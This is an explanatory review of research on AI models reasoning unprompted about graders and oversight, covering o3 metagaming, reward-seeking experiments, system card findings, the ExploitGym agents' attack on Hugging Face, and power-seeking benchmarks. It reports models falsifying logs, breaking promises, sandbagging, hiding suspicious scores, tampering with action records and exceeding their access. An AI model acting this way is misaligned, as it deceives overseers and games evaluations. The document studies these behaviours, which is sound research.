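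Herd argues that reinforcement learning may not prevent this, even though an agent that drops its task to reconsider its purpose will usually fail. Those failures discourage such thoughts, but as the thoughts become rare, so do the failures, and the pressure against the thoughts fades as in the formula with $p(1-p)$. Training may therefore leave a tendency too weak to show up in the training tasks, which an unfamiliar situation could bring out again. Developers could provoke this kind of thinking during training and discourage it, but he doubts they could do so thoroughly without also damaging the useful habit of asking what the user meant.

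The weak point in his argument is the step from asking why a task is being done to asking where the aims behind it came from. People regularly ask why they are doing a piece of work but seldom ask why they have the aims they have, although nothing prevents them. If a model's habits come largely from human writing, as Roger thinks, it may stop where people usually stop. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that tested this directly. The closest one he knew of, from 2024, tested whether models of the GPT-4 generation moved sensibly from a smaller goal back to the larger one it served, but did not test what they thought of the largest goal. Mallen nonetheless wrote in his follow-up that reflection and deliberation, which his model leaves out, "might be the dominant cause" of what motivates AIs.

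## Do language models reason about how they are graded without being asked?

If reinforcement learning strengthens whatever thoughts help a model score well, thoughts about graders should become more common during training. The closest study of whether they do is *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which examines o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The finished model sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that a task looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The paper traces these remarks back through o3's training to find where they came from.

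Bronson Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI, so they could study checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training. They looked at a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety or alignment training.

### What counts as metagaming

In a tabletop role-playing game, players metagame when they use something they know from outside the game to decide what their characters do. A player might send her character down the left corridor because she noticed the organizer checking his notes on the right one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story its task presents. For example, a model writing code to sort a list is metagaming if it wonders which hidden tests somebody will run on the code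 when the task mentions none, but not if it only works out how to sort the list.

A model can metagame without a settled view about whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and its guesses can be wrong. For example, it might realize that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction, including dangerous ones. Reasoning about scoring doesn't count as metagaming if the task supplies all the information. Metagaming is therefore nearly the same as taking up unprompted questions about overseers, except that some of the tasks raise the subject themselves. In one, the model learns from its instructions that it is in an evaluation, so only its further guesses about the evaluation are unprompted.

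Some of the transcripts are easy to follow because the model's guess about an overseer bore directly on what to do next, like the report-writing agent's guess about its reviewer. In one task, the model had instructions not to use code for its working. It considered running some anyway as part of its private reasoning, then decided that someone monitoring the conversation would see this and concluded that it had better obey. In another, it had to give a review board a copy of survey answers that it had already submitted in private. It noticed that it could lie because the board couldn't check the copy, but then worried about a hidden evaluation that would compare the two sets of answers.

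To count such thoughts, Schoen and Nitishinskaya had a language model read the chains of thought and flag metagaming, and they added narrower checks for particular tasks. Their percentages are shares of attempts that contain at least some of this reasoning. Searching for obvious words would have missed part of it, because as training went on, the model being trained increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for things outside the task's scenario that might oversee or score it. The researchers had to read a great many transcripts by hand to notice this.

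### How it grew during training

Over this stretch of training, the share of alignment-test attempts in which the model mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tasks. The checkpoints never made such remarks when they worked on hard engineering problems. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both the alignment tests and the engineering problems. More recent training runs at OpenAI have shown a similar increase.

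The rise on alignment tests must have come from habits the model learned on other tasks, such as guessing at hidden checks on engineering problems.

When the researchers asked the checkpoints to tell tests from real use, later ones did not do significantly better than earlier ones. Training seems to have made the model more likely to raise the question but not much better at answering it. An ideal planner would take up a question more often only if it could answer it more accurately or if more depended on the answer. The evidence isn't decisive, because the model may have gotten better at guessing what a grader rewards, which is a different skill from recognizing a test.

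Longer chains of thought, which give any thought more chances to appear, can't explain the rise either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked this in a test called Log Falsification, in which the model records values above a permitted limit and has a strong incentive to falsify the log. The share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily, while tokens per attempt stayed about the same.

The model also reasoned about "reward" more often and searched its surroundings more often for a grader it assumed was there.

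In the test with the survey and the review board, the model's private answers supposedly decide which new powers it will get, and the board will refuse those powers if the board's copy looks too power-seeking. As training went on, the model reasoned more about hidden oversight and considered a wider range of ideas about what the test rewarded. But it took the misaligned action at a high rate both at the beginning and at the end, with no significant net change.

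A thought that changes no choice has no value to an ideal planner, so this result counts against the idea that the model was spending its thinking where it was useful. However, the overall rate can't rule out that guesses about oversight led the model to lie in some attempts and be honest in others, in roughly equal numbers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did find metagaming alongside both good and bad behavior. Earlier work by Schoen and other researchers showed that remarks about alignment tests affected how often the finished o3 misbehaved, so at least some of these thoughts do matter.

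### Calculation or association?

A model could write about graders because knowing how it is graded would help it choose what to do, or because something in the prompt resembles the many texts about tests in its training data. A comparison by Schoen and Nitishinskaya helps separate these explanations. In one version of a question-and-answer test, they told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gives a model with the goal of being deployed a reason to answer badly on purpose. In the other version, scoring below that threshold would block deployment. Both versions mention the same evaluation, threshold and penalty, but over the course of training, talk of being in an evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, by a wide variety of measures.

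The value of a computation explains why the two versions might differ. Suppose the model values deployment at 10 and answering correctly at 4. It also thinks there is an even chance that the threshold is real, and that otherwise its score won't affect deployment. In the first version, answering well is worth 4 if the threshold is real and 14 if it isn't, which averages 9. Answering badly is worth 10 either way, so if the model can't find out whether the threshold is real, its best choice is to answer badly. If it could find out, it would answer badly only when the threshold was real and would average 12, so finding out is worth 2. In the second version, answering well is worth 14 whether or not the threshold is real. Nothing the model could learn about the evaluation would change its answer, so finding out is worth nothing.

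This comparison is the study's best evidence that the model's thinking went where it could affect a decision, but it is not conclusive. A rule that punishes good scores is strange, and a model has probably met such rules mostly in writing about AI safety tests. A prompt that reminded it of that writing could produce the same pattern without any calculation. The calculation also makes sense only if the model cares about deployment, which is a guess.

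Other findings look more like association than planning. Across the five tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied most closely, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and it didn't run these tests. The model used the name loosely for anything related to deception, evaluation or alignment, often while recalling "similar tasks" that may never have existed. A model planning around its grader would need to know who the grader was. Using one name for almost everything in the field looks like a habit picked up from text, and it could easily mislead the model about what a particular grader would accept.

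### What alignment training changed

OpenAI gave o3 further training in safety and alignment before releasing it. The table compares how often metagaming appeared before and after.

| Test | What the model might do wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | Falsify a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible Coding Task | Claim to have finished a task that can't be done | 62.1% | 58.3% |
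| Sandbagging QA | Answer badly on purpose to avoid a bad consequence | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In Log Falsification, misaligned actions fell as well, from 95.2% of attempts to 0.7%. The model may have learned to keep an honest log for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its guesses about who was checking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which. In Sandbagging QA, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and the finished model seemed to answer badly at least partly because of how a good score would affect its deployment or abilities. This gives some support to the assumption that the model cares about its deployment and abilities.

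Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest why alignment training might not stop models from reasoning about how they are graded. A model can do well in such training by working out what the training rewards. If it guesses wrong and scores badly, the smallest change that would fix the problem is a slightly better guess about the grader. Learning to act for the sake of the user, or of the rules its developers have published, would be a larger change, and the model can score well without it.

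Metagaming was rare in real use. In a sample of recent conversations between OpenAI staff and Codex, the company's coding agent, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about one in 10,000. In a sample from ChatGPT, they confirmed it in about three replies in 10,000. The two rates come from different models and count different things, so they can't be compared. Both could be too low, because reviewers only confirmed cases that had been flagged. The model did not realize that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases. A goal-driven model would have little reason to think about graders while helping someone with a recipe, and a model that merely associates graders with test-like prompts would also rarely mention them there, so the low rates fit both explanations.

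### Would the answer change what the model does?

Counting thoughts shows how often a model considers a question, but not how much its behavior depends on the answer. In July 2026, a second team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, which also included Schoen and Nitishinskaya, measured this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al.). The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

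Ordinary observation can't show whether a model is reasoning about its grader, because a model that serves the user and one that serves the grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. The researchers had to create cases where the user and the grader wanted different things. Writing the grader's preference into the prompt wasn't enough, because a capable model may disbelieve it or treat it as a trap. In one transcript, a model didn't trust the stated preference and chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that.

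Instead, they changed the model's beliefs with a method called synthetic document finetuning. They generated thousands of articles, memos, transcripts and textbook passages from an imaginary world in which some claim is true, and trained the model on them. The documents described what people or institutions prefer, not how an AI behaves, so the model couldn't copy its behavior from them.

Early attempts showed that teaching a model one new belief was not enough to tell whose preferences it was following. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership must agree with the law. Similarly, a model that learned that its grader liked a style might adopt it because it assumed users liked it too.

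The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one story, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are swapped. If $R$ is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader likes them, users don't})-R(\text{users like them, grader doesn't}).$$

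A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of about zero. The team used three style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. They also set every pair of four authorities against each other: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, European law. This took 36 retrained copies of each of four checkpoints from the o3 run.

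Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whichever other authority it conflicted with. Their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was strong on short Python problems but mixed on longer agentic coding tasks and on problems that combined code with a moral dilemma. One possible explanation is that later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, which would have enlarged any preference they already had. The team examined this and several other explanations and judged that none accounted for the results.

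The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a particular file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. The researchers gave one copy of a checkpoint the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and the leadership wants honesty. They gave another copy the same belief with the two roles swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

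| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With the same task and tool, whether the late model kept or broke a promise depended mostly on what it believed about its grader. The early model's behavior depended far less on this belief. Log Falsification showed the same pattern. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership counts any broken promise as a failure, even if the agent finishes the task. But it reasoned that the grader runs tests, and that these would fail if the model kept its promise, so it decided to make the promise and break it.

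An agent like the late checkpoint has a strong reason to find out what its grader wants, because the answer determines what it does. This gives a reason for the habit that the metagaming study counted. But the researchers planted the model's belief about its grader, so the experiment shows more about how the model acts on such a belief than about whether it would try to form one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can think about its overseers and then ignore what they want, or follow a grader's wishes that appear in its task without ever wondering about them.

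The team has some evidence that the o3 checkpoints looked for information about how they were graded. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, they opened or searched for a grading script in up to a third of attempts. They wrote about graders in 30–32% of attempts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of attempts, the model acted on the grader without writing about it, and a count based on the chain of thought would have missed these.

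To check that the method measures what it should, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b already did so before training. The researchers then tried the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. This fits the impression Redwood had already formed that Kimi K2.5 learned to cheat less thoroughly.

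The evidence for an increase over training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming problems. The method also took a lot of adjustment to make it work. If researchers found no reward-seeking with it in a new model, they couldn't be sure whether the model lacked the tendency or the documents hadn't had their intended effect.

### What the critics dispute

One critic objected to the metagaming study's definition. He argued that a model can't know which thoughts belong to a task without considering who wrote it and why, which already counts as metagaming under that definition. Suppose someone asks a model to write a function that sorts a list. She might think the model shouldn't consider how she will check the function, or she might expect it to do so, as a careful programmer would before handing in her work. The request reads the same in both cases. In the critic's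 view, "metagaming" describes what the researchers hoped the model would leave out rather than anything the model did.

A co-author of the study agreed that the definition is loose and could be better. But he thought it picks out something real in clearer cases, such as a model that decides not to cheat because somebody might be monitoring its actions, when its task mentioned no monitor. The objection weakens the individual percentages more than the trend. Another reader might draw the line elsewhere, so nobody can say exactly what it means that 54.9% of attempts contained metagaming. But the same measure was applied to early and late checkpoints, so the difference between them still shows that something changed.

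The critic also objected to one of the published transcripts, in which a late checkpoint sees an ordinary benchmark question and has to say whether the text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model spends a long time trying to remember which data set the question came from. The critic found the prompt's wording so vague that he had to look up the original paper to work out the intended answer, and he said a prompt like this invites a model to consider why anyone would ask. The co-author replied that they had included the transcript to show how tangled such reasoning can become, and should have explained this. The critic is right that the transcript is poor evidence of unprompted thinking, because the prompt raises the subject of oversight. The counts don't depend on the transcript, since it isn't from one of the five tests.

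Both studies rely on language models as judges. In the metagaming study, a model decides what counts as metagaming, and the critic could not find the instructions given to that model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report some judging errors. For instance, one judge took a remark that tasks of this kind often depend on ethical decisions as a sign that the model knew it was in an alignment test. The main results of the reward-seeking study depend less on a judge's judgment, because a program can count quotation marks and check whether the model used a forbidden tool. The study's transcripts are labeled as cherry-picked, so they illustrate the behavior without showing how common it is.

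It is unclear why models reason this way. A model may want a high score for its own sake, or because scoring well protects some other goal, as with Carlsmith's schemer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say these motives may be hard to tell apart, because either would lead a model to think about graders. Researchers also debate a toy test in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt shows a grader that rewards even ones. In one transcript, a late checkpoint returned 4. In a follow-up with similar tasks, it sometimes followed the grader even after a warning that people would read its reasoning if it did, and it often argued that the warning was a bluff.

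One reader found this reassuring. He argued that a schemer would avoid giving itself away over something so small, so the model probably cares only about its immediate reward. A member of the research team replied that nothing in the model's training so far had punished it for looking misaligned, so it had no reason to expect a penalty for following the hint. It also often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that its developers wanted to see how cunning it could be. The researcher concluded that nobody can yet tell what kind of model it is. The argument about unprompted questions doesn't depend on which motive the model has, because either would give it a reason to think about its graders, though the two kinds of model would act differently once no grader was watching.

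The same critic also asked why models are so useful in everyday work if they pursue their graders' approval so hard. He raised this after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. He used OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models daily, and said they almost never cheated when he discussed software design with them, where no hidden answer exists. They did have fixed habits, such as irritating turns of phrase, that persisted after he explained that he disliked them. He thought a model that was really trying to please its judge would have adapted. He suggested that models pursue a score mainly in situations that look like graded tasks.

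The co-author answered that other people do see models cheat fairly regularly in ordinary coding, and that the critic gave his own experience too much weight. The two disagree less than the exchange suggests. The critic accepted that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, and Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as something a model may do on one kind of task and not on another. The low rates in ChatGPT and Codex also fit the critic's suggestion. But we can't infer from them how a model behaves on a long job that it does alone and that ends with a score, because such a job looks much more like training than a conversation does.

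### Thoughts that stay out of the text

Anthropic has reported similar habits in its models in the system cards it publishes, which describe its tests of each new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, describes a tendency to reason about how graders would judge the model's outputs. Anthropic considered the effects on behavior modest but the trend worth watching. Højmark and colleagues note that, according to the same card, versions of the model early in training speculated about what a hypothetical grader would probably check and shaped their work to suit it. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 made written remarks about being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models did.

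These findings broaden the evidence beyond a single OpenAI model, but a count of written remarks can miss a great deal. A model can base its answer on a guess about its grader without writing it down, and training that discourages such remarks may stop the remarks without stopping the guessing. A fall like the one in Log Falsification, from 54.9% to 2.7%, is therefore an upper limit on how much the thinking itself fell, and the true fall could be much smaller.

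Anthropic has also looked for thoughts its models don't write down by examining the numbers inside the models as they work. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of this kind found signs that Opus 4.8 was thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on the same subject, and Højmark and colleagues report an episode from it in which the model did write down its motive. After gaining unauthorized access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would "look suspicious if anyone checks".

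The fullest measurements concern Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that Anthropic released in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the model's rates of reasoning about being graded "significant, and not always verbalized", and reports that awareness of graders grew during training and was lower in real use. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's summary of the card, reports that in coding tasks where cheating the grader was easy, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of grading, and in 6% the model was trying to exploit the grader. In real use the rate was about 3%. So in roughly three-quarters of the training episodes with hidden awareness, the model seems to have had the grader in mind without trying to exploit it.

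Anthropic also tested whether these hidden thoughts have any effect. Højmark and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of its grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. This is good evidence that thinking about graders raised the model's reward, as it would have to for training to reinforce it. The gain may be superficial. According to the agency's summary, the thoughts affected how the model presented its work, such as how often it added caveats or stressed its own openness, but not the code itself.

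Methods that look inside a model also make errors, and they don't settle every disagreement between measurements. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's card, notes that Anthropic found more written awareness of evaluations in Opus 4.8 than in its recent predecessors, while Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite. Anthropic thought the Petri result was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the company underestimates how often the model recognizes a test, and that the chain of thought hides some of its reasoning. It also objects that most of the judges in these assessments come from the same model family as the model they are judging, so their agreement may only reflect a shared assumption. For example, a judge that treats wondering what a grader wants as normal may not flag it in another model.

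## What do AI agents think about on very hard tasks, and with no task at all?

How much an agent gains from thinking about an unasked question depends on what else it could do with its time. The report-writing agent thought about its reviewer first because polishing the report would add little. If the assigned work can't succeed, any question with the slightest promise is a better use of the agent's time. If the agent has no assigned work, every question it takes up is one nobody asked. Researchers have observed language-model agents in both situations. They have also tested agents that have an ordinary task and a chance to gather resources or protect themselves while doing it.

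### When the task can't be done

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of computer-security exercises. In each exercise, the agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

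*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what these agents were trying to do. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI going through about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents first helped each other with the exercises as set. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into the programs. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained the wrong way. From then on, they put most of their shared effort into how they would be scored. Wijk and colleagues believe that three projects to get past the scorer made up most of the activity on the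 message board from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began. The attack grew out of these projects, because the agents hoped to find material on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack.

OpenAI was not using the check the agents feared. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents would have received full marks for the answers they already had.

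The value of a computation explains why the agents turned to other subjects. If an exercise has no solution, another hour of work on it adds nothing to the score, so an agent does better to think about something that might. Some agents also explicitly weighed possible gains against losses. One planned an experiment on the scoring but dropped it because it expected the experiment to help in fewer than 5% of cases and thought the risk of spoiling its own result was perhaps more than 20%. Another still had much of its budget left but agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn something, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

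The agents' instructions partly prompted them to think about scoring. They were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail, so a careful agent would have to think about what counted as using the flaw. The agents went much further, and many recognized that the attack was outside their task and wrong.

An ideal planner that wrongly believed there was a check, as they did, could also have spent effort on beating it, so their effort wasn't necessarily a failure to think where it was useful. Suppose an agent has an answer that will earn 100 if there is no check and nothing if there is one, and it is 90% sure that there is one. Submitting the answer at once has an expected value of 10. A project with a 20% chance of beating the check raises that to 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. If the effort counts as a loss of 5, the agent expects to gain 13 from the project, although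 it actually gains nothing because there is no check to beat.

The agent also has little reason to test its belief first. Finding out whether the check exists would save it the 5 only in the one case in ten where there is no check, so the answer is worth 0.5. An agent that is confident but wrong can therefore stay wrong, even if it values every thought correctly. The saving would have been much larger for hundreds of agents working for days. Some of them ran experiments to learn about the real scorer, but the investigators found that the experiments revealed only a little about it.

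Other behavior is harder to explain if agents think only about their own scores. Several agents ran experiments that ended their own runs and could help only the other agents. An agent whose score is already lost gives up little by doing this, but it gains nothing either. One researcher at OpenAI noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, so they may have kept doing so.

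The agents also worried selectively about the scorer. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. In every case the investigators saw, these agents' written reasoning was about the automated scorer, not people. Yet they didn't seem interested in altering their chains of thought, which a scorer with the full record could also have read. An ideal planner that believed the scorer was checking would have worried about both.

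We can't tell from the incident how often agents turn to such questions. The investigators' largest set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, and these agents were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Messages also give an incomplete picture of what agents think about, since an agent might work on its exercise without mentioning it and write to the others only about the scorer. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, which the investigators could not run themselves.

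The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to get through the material. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication. The investigators acknowledge that when they made some drafting decisions, they considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

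### When nobody sets a task

An ideal planner with no goal has no way to rank questions, so the argument about unprompted questions gives no prediction for it. But a run without a task can show whether a model has aims of its own. A model that aimed to get more computing power, or to keep running, would have time to pursue those aims.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Stefan Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time three times each, telling each agent in its prompt that it had "no external task" and could do what it wanted. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent ended each cycle by writing a private note to itself for the next. The agent could also store memories and message a human operator, who answered but usually did not start conversations.

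The 18 runs fell into three groups. In seven, the agent gave itself a project and carried it out. One copy of OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find food, devised a new search method based on their behavior, programmed it, and checked the program for errors. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A copy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong, and revised its account of how it worked. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. One copy of Claude Opus 4.1 compared its identity to a jazz improvisation. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were projects, and all three runs of Opus 4.1 were philosophy.

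No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its limits or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. The agents did take an interest in the operator, and the average number of messages they sent him per run ranged from 0.7 for o3 to 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Mostly they asked about their purpose and surroundings, or discussed ideas. The closest any agent came to studying the operator for advantage was when Opus 4.1 treated their exchange as a game and asked what would count as winning. The operator replied that the game wasn't infinite, since he was mortal, and the agent wrote about how an ending gives things meaning. It didn't use his answer to manipulate him, though someone planning to do so might begin with the same question.

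These runs gave the models little opportunity to seek resources, since an agent could ask the operator for more but couldn't take any, and it had only ten cycles to form a plan. The prompt described the agent as designed for exploration and told it to choose what to explore, so an agent that explored was partly following instructions. And 18 runs are too few to exclude rare behavior. Even if agents sought resources in 15% of runs, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 18. The true uncertainty is larger, because Szeider used settings that make a model's outputs vary little, so three runs of one model tell us less than three independent trials would.

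A much larger study, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), found that most models did very little. It put ten models, most of them small or old, into simulated public offices. One office planned hospital staffing and another divided up a city budget. The agents could read and write files, which contained unfinished work such as reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the records. In 1,800 of the 2,400 runs, the prompt set no task and was as open as "Do what you want." The agents read the office's records in 97% of these runs, but in 80% they wrote nothing and continued until they ran out of turns or time. They spent over a quarter of all their turns rereading files.

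In a comparison of nine of the models, the agents mentioned at least one piece of the office's unfinished business in 72% of the open runs but worked on one in only 4.3%. In about a third of the open runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. An ideal planner that cared about the office's work would take up these unasked questions without one, because the value of a question doesn't depend on who raises it.

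Kozachek and Srivastava also counted attempts to test the limits of the environment, which made up 0.7% of turns. In most of these turns, the agent reasoned about software it could not load. Few were attempts to escape. The agents could not message anyone, so an agent that would have asked for guidance appears in the results as idle.

Newer models may be less passive. With the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on some of the unfinished work in 87% of its runs, far more often than the older models. In 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the office's records.

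In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 copies of Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours each. They were the most active agents in these studies. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and there was no score. The agents built towers, tried bowling, laid out constellations and tested the island's physics. One found that throwing the rock hard enough produced more cubes. It called this a fundamental change in what it could build, then used 31 cubes to spell its name.

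The agent had been stacking the rock and some cubes to reach the island's highest point when it happened to notice that a hard impact from the rock produced new cubes. It then threw the rock several more times to make sure. It valued the extra cubes because it had things to build, much as Omohundro's chess robot wants money for chess books.

This kind of play also turned out to be useful. Cloos and colleagues later gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest tower in a fixed time, and those that had spent thirty hours on the island generally did better than newcomers. When the researchers deleted an agent's notes on a technique, the agent did worse on the task that needed that technique. So a question with no immediate use can be worth asking if the agent will face unknown tasks later, though nobody had told these agents that they would.

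The island agents' curiosity came partly from a file in their workspace that described them as curious, easily bored and interested in learning. The researchers ran five more agents without the file, and with a shorter prompt, to see how much the agents' behavior depended on it. Instructions can also discourage independence. In *OpenLife* (2026), which followed six long-running agents that talked with people and with each other, the default prompt told the agents not to pursue self-preservation, copying themselves, resources or power. At first they did almost nothing except respond to messages, so the team removed the instructions that discouraged independence. The early period therefore can't show what the agents would have done if left to themselves.

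An experiment by the startup Emergence AI suggests that agents' behavior depends heavily on the model. The company ran five simulated societies for up to 15 days, four with a single family of models each and one with a mixture. According to Fortune (2026), the society of Claude agents was stable and had no crime, while the Grok agents committed 183 crimes and died out within four days. Each society was run only once, so some of that difference may be luck.

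### When a test looks for power-seeking

The third kind of evidence comes from benchmarks that give a model an ordinary goal and check whether it tries to gain resources, survive or deceive. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He et al., 2025) introduced one of the best known, InstrumentalEval. It has 76 scenarios in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving people. A second model rates how clearly each answer shows the behavior.

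Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, applied it to successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published copies from throughout its training. The smaller of the two models they tested (seven billion parameters) showed instrumental behavior in 19 scenarios (25.0%) before reinforcement learning and the stage just ahead of it. This rose to 35 scenarios (46.1%) early in reinforcement learning and fell to 9 (11.8%) by the end. The larger model's rate fell from 35.5% before these stages to 22.4% at the end, though the researchers tested it only at those two points.

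If reinforcement learning generally taught models to seek resources or protect themselves, we would expect the final rate to be the highest. The researchers suggest that the rate fell because the training rewarded correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, where seeking resources, protecting oneself and deceiving others do little to help. The same reasoning explains why o3 thought about graders more often as its training went on, while these behaviors became rarer in OLMo-3. Guessing about the grader can raise a score on almost any task, unlike planning to avoid shutdown.

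The size of the early rise is doubtful. At the peak, the first judge model counted 46% of answers as instrumental, but a second judge agreed with it on only 55.3% of the scenarios. A judge that guessed without reading the answers would have agreed with the first between 46% and 54% of the time. By the end of training, agreement was 88.2%, so we can be more confident that the final rate is low.

A more basic objection is that many of the scenarios suggest the answer. In one, the model is helping to organize a climate conference that some influential skeptics plan to attend. It is asked to describe its plans, including steps "that humans may not immediately notice", and whether it would consider subtle ways of managing disruption. In another, the model must report on a delayed project to a boss who may replace it and cares only about results. A model that describes hidden steps in the first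 case is answering the question it was given. These scenarios can show what a model will write when someone raises the subject, but not whether the model would have raised it unprompted.

Alparslan and colleagues tested for part of this problem by labeling each scenario for whether it used harmful language, appealed to a social good, or treated people as obstacles. These labels explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and the fall over training remained after the researchers removed one consistent effect of harmful wording. This is evidence that the fall is real, because every version of the model saw the same wording. It doesn't show that the model would take up such questions 12% or 46% of the time without a hint.

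Other tests show how much hints can matter. In *SchemeArena* (2026), adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt sharply raised the rate of scheming, to between 74% and 81% for the four models tested, which included OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper concludes that current agents often need such a goal in the prompt to scheme reliably. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of this research, describes an experiment in which models playing a powerful chess program sometimes altered the board in their own favor, especially when told that they could not win by normal play. This is partly a hint about what to think of, but the model also learns that direct work would not succeed, as was the case for the agents given impossible exercises.

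A better test would give agents realistic work and never mention the behavior of interest. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) came close to this by having seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, look after a Linux computer. Each run had ten tasks, such as creating a user account with limited permissions, and the models completed 2,800 tasks. The researchers chose tasks in which extra permissions or resources would help but weren't necessary. A judge model flagged actions that went beyond what the task required, and people reviewed the flagged actions.

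The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks for power-seeking, and the reviewers agreed on 40, about 1.4% of all tasks. After correction for the judge's errors, the models' rates ranged from zero to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and it often started on later tasks without being asked because it could see their names in a list. The researchers attributed much of this to confusion. To check that their method could detect power-seeking, they explicitly told the same model to acquire privileges and persist when told to stop, and the judge flagged every run.

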